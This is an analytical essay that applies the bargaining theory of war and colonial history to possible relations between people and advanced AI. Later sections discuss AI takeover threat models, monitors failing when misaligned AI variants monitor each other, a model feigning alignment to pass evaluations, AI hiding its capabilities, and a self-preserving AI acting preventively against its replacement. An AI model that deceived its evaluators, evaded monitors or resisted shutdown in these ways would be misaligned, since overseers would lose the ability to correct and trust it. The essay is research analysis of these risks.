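Suppose the villagers in the example can see the shift coming. They look ahead ten periods, with power balanced in the first and the newcomers stronger in the other nine. If they fight now, they have an even chance of holding all the land, and the war costs them 20 a period. Fighting is therefore worth 30 a period on average, or 300 in all. If they wait, they can have at most 100 in the first period and 15 in each of the others, a total of 235. They would rather fight, even if the newcomers offered them all the land in the first period.

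Both sides would do better if the newcomers could bind themselves to leave the villagers 50 in every period. The villagers would get 500, and the newcomers would get 530, including the first period's trade, compared with 300 from fighting now. But once the newcomers were stronger, they could get 85 a period by fighting, so the villagers have no reason to believe the promise. As Fearon puts it, the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept". Neither side in this example fears a surprise attack.

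The villagers would wait if a war cost them more than 26.5 a period. They might also wait if the newcomers still gained 30 from trade after the shift. The newcomers would then leave them at most 45, and the villagers would do better by waiting than by fighting if they expected to get at least about 22. They could not be sure of getting that much, because in Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands and leaves its rival only just enough to prevent a war.

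His condition for fighting early is:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war, measured in periods' worth of land. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a side values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9 and c is 1, a rise in the rising side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to cause a war, since 0.04 is greater than 0.01.

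That seems too easy. The cost in this model is paid once, so it becomes trivial compared with an endless future of owning the land. Powell (2006) points out this problem in a related model of Fearon's and prefers to assume that war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over, in every later period. If both are very patient and the rising side's chance of winning jumps by Δ, the declining side prefers to fight when:

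Δ(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the land's value, the rising side's chance of winning has to jump by more than 0.25 to cause a war. A jump from 0.5 to 0.9 would be enough, since 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. But if the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight steps of 0.05, the product at each step is only 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, so the declining side makes a concession and keeps the peace. It ends up just as weak as after the sudden jump, even though conceding was better than fighting at every step.

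Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. The speed of a decline therefore matters as well as its size. This helps explain why many Native nations signed one land cession after another, and why treaty terms could worsen for years before fighting became common.

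Land makes such a decline harder to stop because it is also a source of power. In later work on bargaining over territory, Fearon found that the weaker side may give up land bit by bit without a war. If a little land greatly changes the military odds, the weaker side ends up with almost no land or none, but if land matters less, the concessions lead to a stable division. In the United States, a cession also brought settlers closer to the next nation's land, so the American treaties look more like the outcome in which the weaker side loses all or nearly all of its land.

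Gaining certain pieces of land, such as Powell's examples of a mountain pass or a river, can suddenly change a state's odds of winning a war. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. The Soviet Union then attacked, starting a war that Fearon thinks both governments wanted to avoid.

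The wars of the Great Lakes and the Plains only partly fit the model of early fighting. In 1763 Pontiac's allies attacked while British garrisons were still small and settlers few, which made sense if they expected to grow weaker. But they were also angry about British policy on gifts and gunpowder and about the soldiers in their country, so fear of later decline may have added little to their reasons for fighting. In the Waikato and the Black Hills, the stronger side moved first, after its advantage was already large. Slow concession followed by a push from the stronger side seems to describe these cases better than an early attack by the weaker one.

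A rising side can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon mentions that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, reducing the rivals' reasons to attack. The governments in this history rarely did anything similar for Native peoples. In the Great Lakes, a rival empire did more to protect the villages, because its guns kept the odds of winning a war from shifting too far.

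Powell also describes how peace can end even when power is not shifting. A state may have to spend so much on deterring an enemy that it would rather pay once for a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. No such war followed, as is often the case even when a state has a reason to fight.

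### Trade with stronger caravans

In these models a weak side gets poor terms but may still be able to trade. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) studied villages around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers, in west central Africa, in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, came from the Angolan coast to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns, and they could rob a village and leave before anyone caught them.

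The villagers could not run away, and refusing to trade with a caravan that had robbed them would not stop it from robbing them again. If they kept too little on hand to make robbing them worth the journey, they would also have little to sell. Leeson argues that they solved this problem with credit. A caravan paid in advance with cloth, alcohol or tobacco, which the villagers soon used up, and came back later for ivory or rubber. The villagers had not yet collected these goods when the caravan paid, so it could not steal them, and it had a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.

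This worked only if the middlemen were patient. A caravan that could earn 60 by staying at home and 100 by trading would offer credit only if it valued a payment next season at more than 60 per cent of the same payment today. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the same reasoning to AI, where it also requires patience.

Slaves and livestock were harder to protect because they were already in the village when a caravan arrived. Villages that kept much of their wealth in this form demanded tribute before they would trade. An impatient caravan could ignore the demand and attack, but a patient one would pay for access to a profitable trade. Leeson interprets the tribute as a kind of insurance premium, with peaceful caravans covering some of the losses that violent ones caused.

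His evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders themselves. Credit agreements rarely appear in records from the first half of the century but are common in the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade from Angola and ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. This is what his theory predicts, though fewer Europeans had visited the interior in the earlier decades, which may partly explain why the early records rarely mention credit. Travellers also recorded why they thought people used credit, mostly from the lender's point of view. The German traveller Paul Pogge complained that traders had to wait months or years for their debtors to deliver.

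Credit gave borrowers far from complete protection. The explorer David Livingstone recorded that when a chief could not repay a trader called Hassani, the trader took ten men and ten goats, so credit left those men worse off. Credit also failed to protect the Choctaws, whose debts to deerskin traders helped the United States obtain their land. Unlike a lender in Angola, who needed healthy villagers to collect his ivory, the Choctaws' creditors could be repaid from a land sale, and the buyer had no further use for Choctaw hunters.

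In the formula for the villagers and the newcomers, a caravan that was sure to win at no cost would have p = 1 and c = 0, so the most it would leave the producers is T, what it gains from trade and can't get by force. Credit kept that amount above zero. But a more powerful buyer could force people to produce. Farther north, from the 1890s, agents of the Congo Free State, ruled by King Leopold II of Belgium, took villagers' relatives hostage until the villagers brought in wild rubber. Leeson's study covers only the late precolonial period, so it is good evidence that trade can survive a large difference in strength, but weak evidence about how long.

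### What an observer can learn from a peaceful century

Suppose an observer is trying to tell whether the newcomers are durable or conditional partners. A durable partner would keep fair terms even when it could safely break them, while a conditional partner would keep them only as long as breaking them would leave it worse off. The two behave alike while power is balanced, because the conditional partner also has good reasons to send gifts, attend councils and settle disputes over killings.

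Bayes' rule gives a way to update the observer's opinion:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if durable ÷ chance of the record if conditional)

This illustration assumes that the observer initially considers a durable partner and a conditional partner equally likely. Each has a 1 per cent chance of rupture in any year of balanced power. After a shift in the newcomers' favour, the durable partner's yearly risk stays at 1 per cent, while the conditional partner's rises to 20 per cent. None of these numbers comes from historical data.

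The durable partner and the conditional partner each have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a balanced century without a rupture, so a peaceful century leaves the odds even. After the shift, the durable partner has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the peace for ten years, and the conditional partner about 11 per cent. Ten peaceful years would therefore raise the probability that the partner is durable from 50 to about 89 per cent.

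The century of peace helps rule out a third kind of partner, one too quarrelsome to avoid conflict even when power is balanced. A partner with a 5 per cent yearly risk of rupture would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. An observer could conclude with some confidence that the two sides' customs work under existing conditions, but could not tell from this what will happen under different ones.

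The strength of the evidence from peaceful years after the shift in power depends on the assumed probabilities. If a conditional partner were cautious, with only a 5 per cent yearly risk of rupture after the shift, ten peaceful years would raise the probability that cooperation is durable only to about 60 per cent. The observer may also be unsure whether power has shifted. Amherst thought in 1760 that Britain could dictate to the villages, but the war of 1763 showed that he was too confident. If there is an even chance that power has not shifted, and the original assumptions otherwise hold, ten peaceful years raise the probability to about 64 per cent rather than 89.

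Counting only wars as ruptures would be a more serious mistake. In Powell's slow decline, a conditional partner never has to fight, because the weaker side keeps giving way. The newcomers in the example could use friendly councils to cut the villagers' share from 65 to 2.5, and an observer who recorded the continued peace as evidence of a durable partner would be wrong. A useful record of the period after the shift has to include the terms on land, law and movement, and whether the stronger side left the weaker side more than the weaker side could have held by force.

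The partner may also change, as it did in the Great Lakes when the British and then the Americans replaced the French. A century of French conduct was very little evidence of how either would behave. The British cut back gifts soon after France surrendered Canada, then restored them when war proved expensive. Those few years were better evidence that British generosity was conditional than a much longer peace would have been while France still held Canada.

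### Scoring a case before it is finished

While accommodation in the Great Lakes lasted, it was a censored case, because its outcome was not yet known. White dates it from 1650 to 1815, and it would have looked quite different to historians scoring it at four dates.

| Year of scoring | What the historian could record | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | The French and their allies still need each other, and peace with the Iroquois is near | Unfinished, has lasted at least 50 years |
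| 1750 | The alliance survives, but British traders compete for its members | Unfinished, has lasted at least 100 years |
| 1800 | The villages have lost most of Ohio, but the British are still close enough to help | Probably unfinished, has lasted at least 150 years |
| 1850 | The United States has imposed terms that lasted | Ended in domination after 165 years |

A historian who counted every unfinished case as a success would have recorded a success at each of the first three dates and a failure at the last. The entry for 1800 is the hardest to judge because, although the Treaty of Greenville looks like domination in hindsight, the British had tried to impose terms in the 1760s and had to withdraw them. A careful historian would have waited to see whether the American terms lasted.

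Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They record that each survivor lived at least as long as the study followed them, because counting survivors as cured would make the disease look too mild and leaving them out would make it look too deadly.

This correction does not justify confidence after one peaceful century. Suppose the alliance had a 3 per cent risk of ending each year. Its chance of lasting a hundred years would be about 5 per cent, so the record to 1750 would count against such a high risk but not quite rule it out. At that rate, the alliance would have been more likely than not to end within the next 25 years.

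Even this calculation assumes that the risk is constant. Standard methods for censored data also usually assume that unfinished cases face the same later risks as the cases researchers can still follow. That is reasonable if patients leave a study because they move house, but much less so if a case is unfinished because the event that endangers it has not happened yet. In 1750 no one had observed how the alliance would fare without a rival empire, and no one could have learned this by studying ten more regions with rival empires.

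### Whether cooperation changes the parties

These models take each side's aims as fixed. Fearon does this to isolate the effect of power, so his results can't show that aims are fixed. The best reply to a pessimistic reading is that people who cooperate for generations may come to want different things. They intermarry and have children who have relatives on both sides. Courts and officials develop rules that others come to rely on, and people keep customs without asking each year whether they still benefit from them. Cooperation that was conditional at first could then become durable, and the century of balanced power would matter because it gave people's aims time to change.

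Mohseni's model includes something similar, which he calls care, meaning that the stronger party's own payoff rises when the weaker party does better. Suppose the newcomers in the example come to value the villagers' share half as much as their own. The most they would leave the villagers after the shift then rises from 15 to 40. That is much better for the villagers, but still far less than the 100 the newcomers would once have left them rather than fight. Moderate affection, even when real, may therefore make up for only part of the lost leverage.

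A historian would need evidence from after the shift in power to show that cooperation had changed the parties. If it had, we would expect the stronger side to leave the weaker side better terms than the weaker side could have obtained by force or by withholding trade. When comparing regions where settlers wanted the land equally badly, we would also expect better terms where the earlier cooperation had been longer or closer. This would be hard to establish because there are so few regions to compare and they differ in so many ways.

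Historians can also compare people on the same side. If kinship matters, officials with Native relatives should have resisted land seizures more than colleagues in similar posts without them, even when resistance hurt their careers. Men who liked their neighbours may have been more likely to marry among them, so their children's conduct would be better evidence than their own. Historians would also have to check whether these people had any influence. The Canadian politicians who bought the Hudson's Bay Company's claims in 1869 had few ties to the Métis families of Red River, whatever the Company's traders felt about those families.

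Kinship ties could weaken even within a household when the balance of power changed. Fur traders had long lived with Native women and women of mixed descent, whose relatives helped them trade. In 1830 George Simpson, who governed the Hudson's Bay Company's territory, brought a young English wife to Red River and left a woman of mixed descent with whom he had children. Other senior officers followed his example. The Company had by then absorbed its main rival and had less need of family alliances, so the officers' earlier loyalty seems to have depended more on that need than on a lasting change in values. Many ordinary traders, however, stayed with their families.

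A government obeying a ruling it could ignore would be evidence that law can restrain a stronger side. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, yet the Cherokees still had to leave. Since the 1990s, New Zealand has compensated Māori for historical breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, though it could have refused. This is some of the best evidence that an early agreement can restrain a stronger side, but the compensation came more than a century after the land confiscations, and after Māori protest had made refusal politically damaging.

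If cooperation becomes a habit, payments should continue after the reason for them has gone. The British kept giving annual presents to Great Lakes peoples in Canada for four decades after the War of 1812, although officials repeatedly wanted to save the money. But for much of that time they also feared another American invasion and might have needed warriors again. They ended the presents in the 1850s, when that fear had faded. This timing fits the view that they cooperated because they might need allies better than the view that long cooperation had changed what they wanted.

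## Arguments that carry the history over to AI

The British gave presents to Great Lakes peoples in Canada as long as they thought they might need Native warriors again. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems more powerful than people would still need people in a similar way, and about what would happen if they didn't. Most reason about bargaining in general, and the few who cite colonial history draw quite different lessons from it.

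### Conquistadors and Māori

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses colonial conquest as a precedent for how quickly an AI could take control. He wrote the AI Impacts essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. He argues that these men took control of large regions within a few years, though they started with a tiny share of the world's resources and a fairly modest lead in technology and strategy. An AI might therefore need less of an advantage over humanity than people tend to assume.

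His cases are good evidence that a takeover doesn't have to be slow, but he chose conquests that worked, so they are a poor guide to how often small forces succeed. Spanish expeditions to the Arkansas valley in the same century failed. Cortés and Pizarro also attacked empires whose tribute systems they could take over. A modern economy may resemble those empires more than it resembles the Great Lakes villages, since fairly few organizations run the payment systems, power grids and data centres that everyone else relies on.

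*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum post written partly with AI in mind, looks at what helped the weaker side. Its author, who claims no expertise, thinks Māori kept more of their land and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians did partly because they had muskets, strong forts, leaders the British could negotiate with, and more to trade. But Britain also settled New Zealand about fifty years later than Australia, when a humanitarian movement had made the treatment of Aboriginal people an embarrassment. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of Māori leverage from the effect of that movement. The land confiscations of the 1860s suggest that neither was enough to protect Māori land once there were enough settlers.

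A commenter on the post argues that allying with the Spaniards quickly, as the Tlaxcalans did, was clearly the best strategy in Mexico. The author replies that the Aztecs could not easily tell what the Spaniards wanted, especially since Cortés was acting without his king's approval. People dealing with a new AI system might have the same trouble working out what it wants and whether an agreement with it would bind the next system.

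### A ruler that needs its subjects

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic than most writers on the subject. His colonial evidence is second-hand. He draws on Leeson's study of African caravans and briefly cites Anderson and McChesney's model of American treaties. In his thought experiment, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc that people own, and he removes humanity's protections one at a time.

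If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI will take only part of what they make. The Sauks and Fox had this kind of exit when they moved west in the 1730s, but the herders of the Asian steppe lost theirs when two empires closed in on them.

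A single AI from which nobody can escape would still have a reason for restraint, because people who expect to lose everything will stop producing. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure autocrat taxes his subjects rather than robbing them. If the AI steals everything, it gets S now and a smaller amount, s, in every later period. If it taxes, it gets T in every period. With δ as the value it puts on the next period compared with this one, it prefers to tax when:

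δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For illustration, suppose that S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40. The AI will then tax if it values the next period at least two-thirds as much as this one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AI only short-term aims to make it safer could therefore make a powerful system more destructive.

His last case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance, as the villagers in Leeson's study did with the caravans. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the AI is short-sighted. But his standard for avoiding catastrophe is low. An AI that taxed people heavily and gave them no say would meet it, and so would one that enslaved them but kept them fed and healthy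 enough to work. Historians would call either outcome domination if it happened in a colonial region.

The argument also depends on s being smaller than T, meaning that the AI gets less in the long run by driving people to ruin. This is reasonable for zinc that people have to mine or furs that they have to trap, but much less so for land. If the AI could work the seized land itself and get 50 from it in every later period, it would refrain from seizing it only if δ were at least 1.2, which is impossible. Patience would then make seizure more attractive, because a patient AI would put more weight on the later income from the land. American settlers in Ohio were in roughly this position. They could farm without the villagers, so a threat to stop producing would have meant little to them.

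Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might leave mining to people, for example, because it has better uses for its computing power. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needed nothing they had.

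The East India Company in Bengal is a useful test of the autocrat argument. The Company wanted taxes and needed people to stay and work, so it had a long-term stake in their prosperity. Yet when famine killed a great many Bengalis around 1770, it went on collecting revenue. Many of its officials hoped to get rich quickly and go home, so they did not act with the patience that might have suited the Company. An AI that acted through many copies or subordinate systems could have a similar problem, though it might control them better than the Company's directors in London controlled their agents in Calcutta.

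### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that governments let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their purpose is to protect people rather than AI. They start with a situation in which people and AI would each like to disable the other. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

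A general peace agreement would not help, because the side that broke it could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract in the ordinary way, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

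In this sum, an exchange in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just require more exchanges, but it can also limit the total. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000. Trade beats an attack only if each exchange loses less than 0.06 per cent of the value of the one before. Parties that trade thousands of times a day could easily meet this condition, but parties that meet once a year, as many fur traders did, probably could not.

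Salib and Goldstein cite mostly modern evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These are good reasons to think commerce can reduce conflict, but neither study tests what happens when one side stops needing the other.

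Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal has limits, which depend on how powerful an AI system is. People can reliably control a low-power system, so giving it rights would make little difference to safety. A high-power system could destroy humanity while losing almost nothing, and it would gain nothing from trade. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights would help with the systems in between, which they expect to be the important ones for a long time because of comparative advantage. They add that this advantage could disappear if AI systems ran short of something people need to survive, such as energy. The Great Lakes peoples faced this kind of shortage when settlers wanted their land.

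AI rights might also only delay a conflict. An AI could use its earnings to grow until it no longer had a reason to cooperate, and then attack people who could have beaten it earlier. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also would not grant AI systems a right to copy themselves or a general right to privacy.

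The East India Company's early history shows why such rules might be needed. The Mughals let the Company resume trading after defeating it, and seventy years later it took Bengal. The comparison is inexact, because the Company owed much of its success to the breakup of the Mughal Empire. Regulators who could inspect an AI system's records would also know more about it than Mughal officials knew about decisions in London.

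In a 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued for granting AI systems freedom. In Mohseni's summary, an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, and satisfying people takes few resources. This has some colonial precedent. Cree families in the far north kept hunting and trapping partly because few settlers wanted to farm there. But their safety depended on newcomers not wanting their land, and Barnett's argument likewise depends on AI not wanting much of what people use.

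### When people are no longer needed

Mohseni gives the most precise argument against relying on exchange, drawing on bargaining theory and biology rather than colonial history. He sets a higher standard than Thompson does by asking whether people would be better off than they were before AI.

In his model, θ is the fraction of its output that an AI could produce without human cooperation. The share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI is x_h, and x̄ is the share that keeps human labour and institutions working. If the AI does not care about people, an exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only when:

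θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

An AI can gain from leaving people enough resources only if the fraction of its output that it would lose without them is larger than the share of resources they need. Suppose they need 25 per cent to live as well as before and 10 per cent to keep working. An AI that would lose 40 per cent of its output without them could gain from leaving them enough, but one that would lose only 10 per cent could not.

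People might also have leverage if they could damage the AI when bargaining failed. If γ is the damage as a fraction of the AI's full output, it will leave them as well off as before only if:

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

In the example, the ability to destroy 20 per cent of the AI's output would be enough, because 10 and 20 together exceed 25. Salib and Goldstein suggest, for example, a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. But Mohseni does not count this relationship as mutualism, his word for one that benefits both sides, because the AI would prefer that people did not exist.

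Neither condition includes the AI's capability. A less capable AI that could do without people might treat them worse than a brilliant one that still needed them. This fits the order of events around the Great Lakes, where the newcomers stopped needing the villagers before they could defeat them.

Mohseni has to assume that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people. He also assumes that human threats will matter less relative to what AI can produce, that AI will bargain more effectively, and that people will have more to lose from a conflict. These assumptions are plausible if AI systems and robots take over all human work, including making chips. But Mohseni grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on people need not end.

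Once an AI needs nothing from people, only its alignment can protect them in his model. He measures alignment as the weight, α, that the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has to be at least:

κx_h ÷ (κx_h + b_H)

Here κ is the AI's output from each unit of resources and b_H is human welfare before AI, which he sets at about 0.63. If people need a quarter of all resources, the minimum is 0.28 when κ is 1 and 0.98 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two kinds of welfare. The rise towards 1 assumes the AI's goals are insatiable, so that it always has a better use for what people consume. If AI made the resources people hold more productive as quickly as its own, people would need a smaller share, and the minimum could stay well below perfect alignment.

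Mohseni and Thompson differ partly because they use different standards. By Thompson's standard, a heavily taxed humanity has escaped catastrophe, but by Mohseni's it has lost its mutualism. They do disagree about comparative advantage, which Thompson relies on to keep human work valuable to the AI. Responding to the economics writer Noah Smith, who makes the same argument, Mohseni says that people may add something to an AI's output and still add less than they cost. Americans soon kept far fewer horses after the tractor arrived, even though horses could still pull carts.

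Thompson and Mohseni also differ on competition. In Thompson's model, rival AI systems restrain one another because people can leave. Mohseni finds that competing bids can raise the human share only up to the value of what people contribute, and copies of one model may not compete at all. The Odawas' experience fits Mohseni's version better. They did well while two empires wanted their trade and warriors, but a third empire would not have helped them if none of the three had wanted either.

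The colonial record does not settle the larger dispute, because newcomers wanted different things in different places. Thompson's ruler resembles the East India Company in Bengal or the fur company in the subarctic, which needed local people to keep working. Mohseni's independent AI is closer to the American government in Ohio, which did not depend on local people's labor. Mohseni's model seems the better guide to a highly automated future, since Thompson assumes that the AI cannot replace its subjects.

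Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), reach a conclusion close to Mohseni's without a formal model. They expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until it is able to take over. Two nuclear-armed countries can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but this stops working if one finds a safe way to win. They remark that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group, though their main comparison is with invasive species. A predator needs its prey, but an AI designed to do people's work might not need people. They would therefore rather build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, so that there would be no rival to negotiate with.

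*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose influence without any AI breaking an agreement. According to Mohseni's summary, they argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought, and that automation would end this reliance. The successive land cessions in the United States are a rough parallel, since each could look like an ordinary agreement. But the stronger party could be a government or company run by people. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the other side in the bargain is whoever controls it.

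People would not all lose leverage at the same time, either. Mohseni finds that a group keeps its leverage only if the AI cannot get the same thing from someone else. The Odawas were in this position at the straits of Michilimackinac. The owners of chip factories and data centres might keep their leverage for much longer than most workers, and in the model they do not have to share what they gain.

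### Partners that people select and retrain

Probably the strongest reason to doubt the colonial analogy is that people make AI systems, whereas none of the peoples in the colonial cases made the newcomers. The Ottawas could refuse a French governor's demands, but they could not decide what Frenchmen would want. AI developers choose which systems to train, release and retire, and they can retrain a system that behaves badly. This gives people a chance to create a partner that would keep fair terms even after it could safely break them.

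Whether they succeed depends partly on how well they can detect failures. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose that aligned variants leave people 25 per cent of their resources, while misaligned variants leave them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take away 40 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 20 per cent, so the misaligned variants still keep more than the aligned ones and spread. The penalty would have to average at least 25 per cent to stop them.

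If the monitors are themselves AI systems, there is an added danger that the penalty for misalignment will shrink as misaligned variants become more common among them. For example, if the monitors would at first catch half of the misaligned variants and take everything from them, the average penalty would start at 50 per cent. Aligned variants would then win only as long as misaligned ones made up less than half of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

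Training also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Developers reward systems that appear cooperative, so a system that has learned to keep fair terms and one that has learned to pass tests may act alike. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of the company's model Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. Because the researchers built in the misalignment, the result shows only that such concealment is possible, not how often ordinary training would cause it.

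An AI could hide its abilities without having hostile aims. Mohseni describes a situation in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A well-aligned system that valued being allowed to continue might then hide its abilities too. A rule based only on capability would give every system the same reason to hide, at the time when people most needed to know how capable it was.

An AI system can also be the declining side. Bengio and colleagues point out that a self-preserving system that expects its developers to replace it might act against them early, even with a poor chance of success. The newcomer then has the motive for a preventive war, because it expects its position to get worse. Colonial officials also worried about losing their posts, but they usually survived being replaced.

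### Whether a middle ground exists yet

White's middle ground required that neither side could compel the other. Salib and Goldstein wrote that people could instantly turn off GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Developers can still shut down the systems they run on their own computers and decide what those systems may do. On that description, people and AI are not on a middle ground, because people set the terms, much as the Mughals did when the English first traded at Surat.

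This weakens any inference from how helpful AI systems have been so far to how they would behave if they were free to choose. Like a French trader who relied on his hosts for food, a system under its developer's control has had little opportunity to show that. Humans are the stronger party for now, so their conduct reveals more about their values than the conduct of AI systems reveals about theirs.

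Human control over AI is not complete. Nobody can recall every copy of a model that the public has downloaded, and an agent that can act on other people's computers is harder to stop than a chatbot. People and AI systems may also come to depend on each other before the systems can resist a shutdown. A hospital or a government office might be able to turn off one AI system but still need others, just as a family near Hudson Bay could refuse a bad hatchet and still need gunpowder.

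The comparison with two peoples could also fail if AI systems turn out to have no aims of their own. The French wanted furs whether or not the Ottawas asked them to. A system that only follows instructions could still do great harm, but the history of people using new tools against others would then be a better guide than the history of the Great Lakes. Mohseni's model requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals that can differ from their developers' intentions, which is a weaker assumption than consciousness or malice.

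### Years instead of generations

The accommodation around the Great Lakes lasted 165 years. If AI develops quickly, a comparable shift in power could take only a few years. In that case, Kokotajlo's conquistadors may be the better precedent for pace, even if AI systems and people began by trading peacefully. By Powell's reasoning, a sudden shift is also more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size.

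Settlers became powerful largely by becoming numerous, and their population took about 25 years to double. Copying an AI system takes very little time, so mainly chips and electricity limit the number of AI workers. Salib and Goldstein worry that AI systems with an unrestricted right to copy themselves could soon outnumber people and act together. Retraining human workers takes much longer than copying AI systems, which would make it harder for people to find new kinds of work that AI systems still needed from them.

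A shorter period would also leave less time for cooperation to change either side's aims. Families around the Great Lakes had generations to intermarry and establish customs. AI systems may have far more conversations with people in a year than French traders had with villagers in a century, but these conversations change a model's aims only if developers train it on the results. People's habits and laws would still change slowly.

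On the other hand, people might be able to stop the shift, whereas villagers on the Great Lakes had no control over births in Pennsylvania or ships leaving Europe. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the move to more independent AI while they are still strong enough. They may do so even when both sides could gain from continuing, because nothing would hold the AI to a promise of good terms later. A device that bound the AI to its promise would solve this, but he thinks people would have to build it while they still had leverage. They would also have to agree among themselves, since a country that halted alone might find that another had carried on.

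### Evidence from 2026

Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and electricity, still depends on people. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of part of this dependence, the share of its AI research that its own models lead. A rising share would suggest that the company needed fewer human researchers for each new model. But even models that led all of the research would need people to make chips and repair power stations, at least until machines could do that work too.

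Like the count of settlers in the next county, a measure of this kind can indicate, while relations are still friendly, that power may be about to shift. It is not evidence of how the stronger side would behave afterwards. Developers have commercial reasons to present their models as capable, so an outside auditor's figures would be more convincing than a company's own.

AI agents also took actions in 2026 that their developers had not authorized. These incidents are more direct evidence of how AI agents behave, though mostly of how they behave under human control. They are evidence against the assumption that agents will respect their limits whenever someone might catch them. They do not by themselves show that an agent wants power, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task may act exactly as one seeking independence would. A year without such incidents would be only weak reassurance,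 because a cautious AI with hostile aims would avoid them until it was stronger.

The response to an incident also matters. In the upper country, the alliance could survive a killing if both sides found a way to settle it. Developers who quickly find an unauthorized action, stop the agent and correct the training have some evidence that sanctions work on current systems. If they took longer to notice each new incident as agents improved, the average penalty in Mohseni's model would be falling, and misaligned variants would be more likely to spread.

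Developers can try to test AI under conditions closer to those that would follow a power shift. Bengio and colleagues mention making an AI believe it is about to be replaced to see whether it tries to escape, but stress that researchers should attempt this only with great care in an isolated environment. A related test would give an agent apparent control of something people needed and a safe way to keep that control. An agent that handed back control would have passed a harder test than one that only obeyed under supervision, provided it hadn't realized it was being tested.
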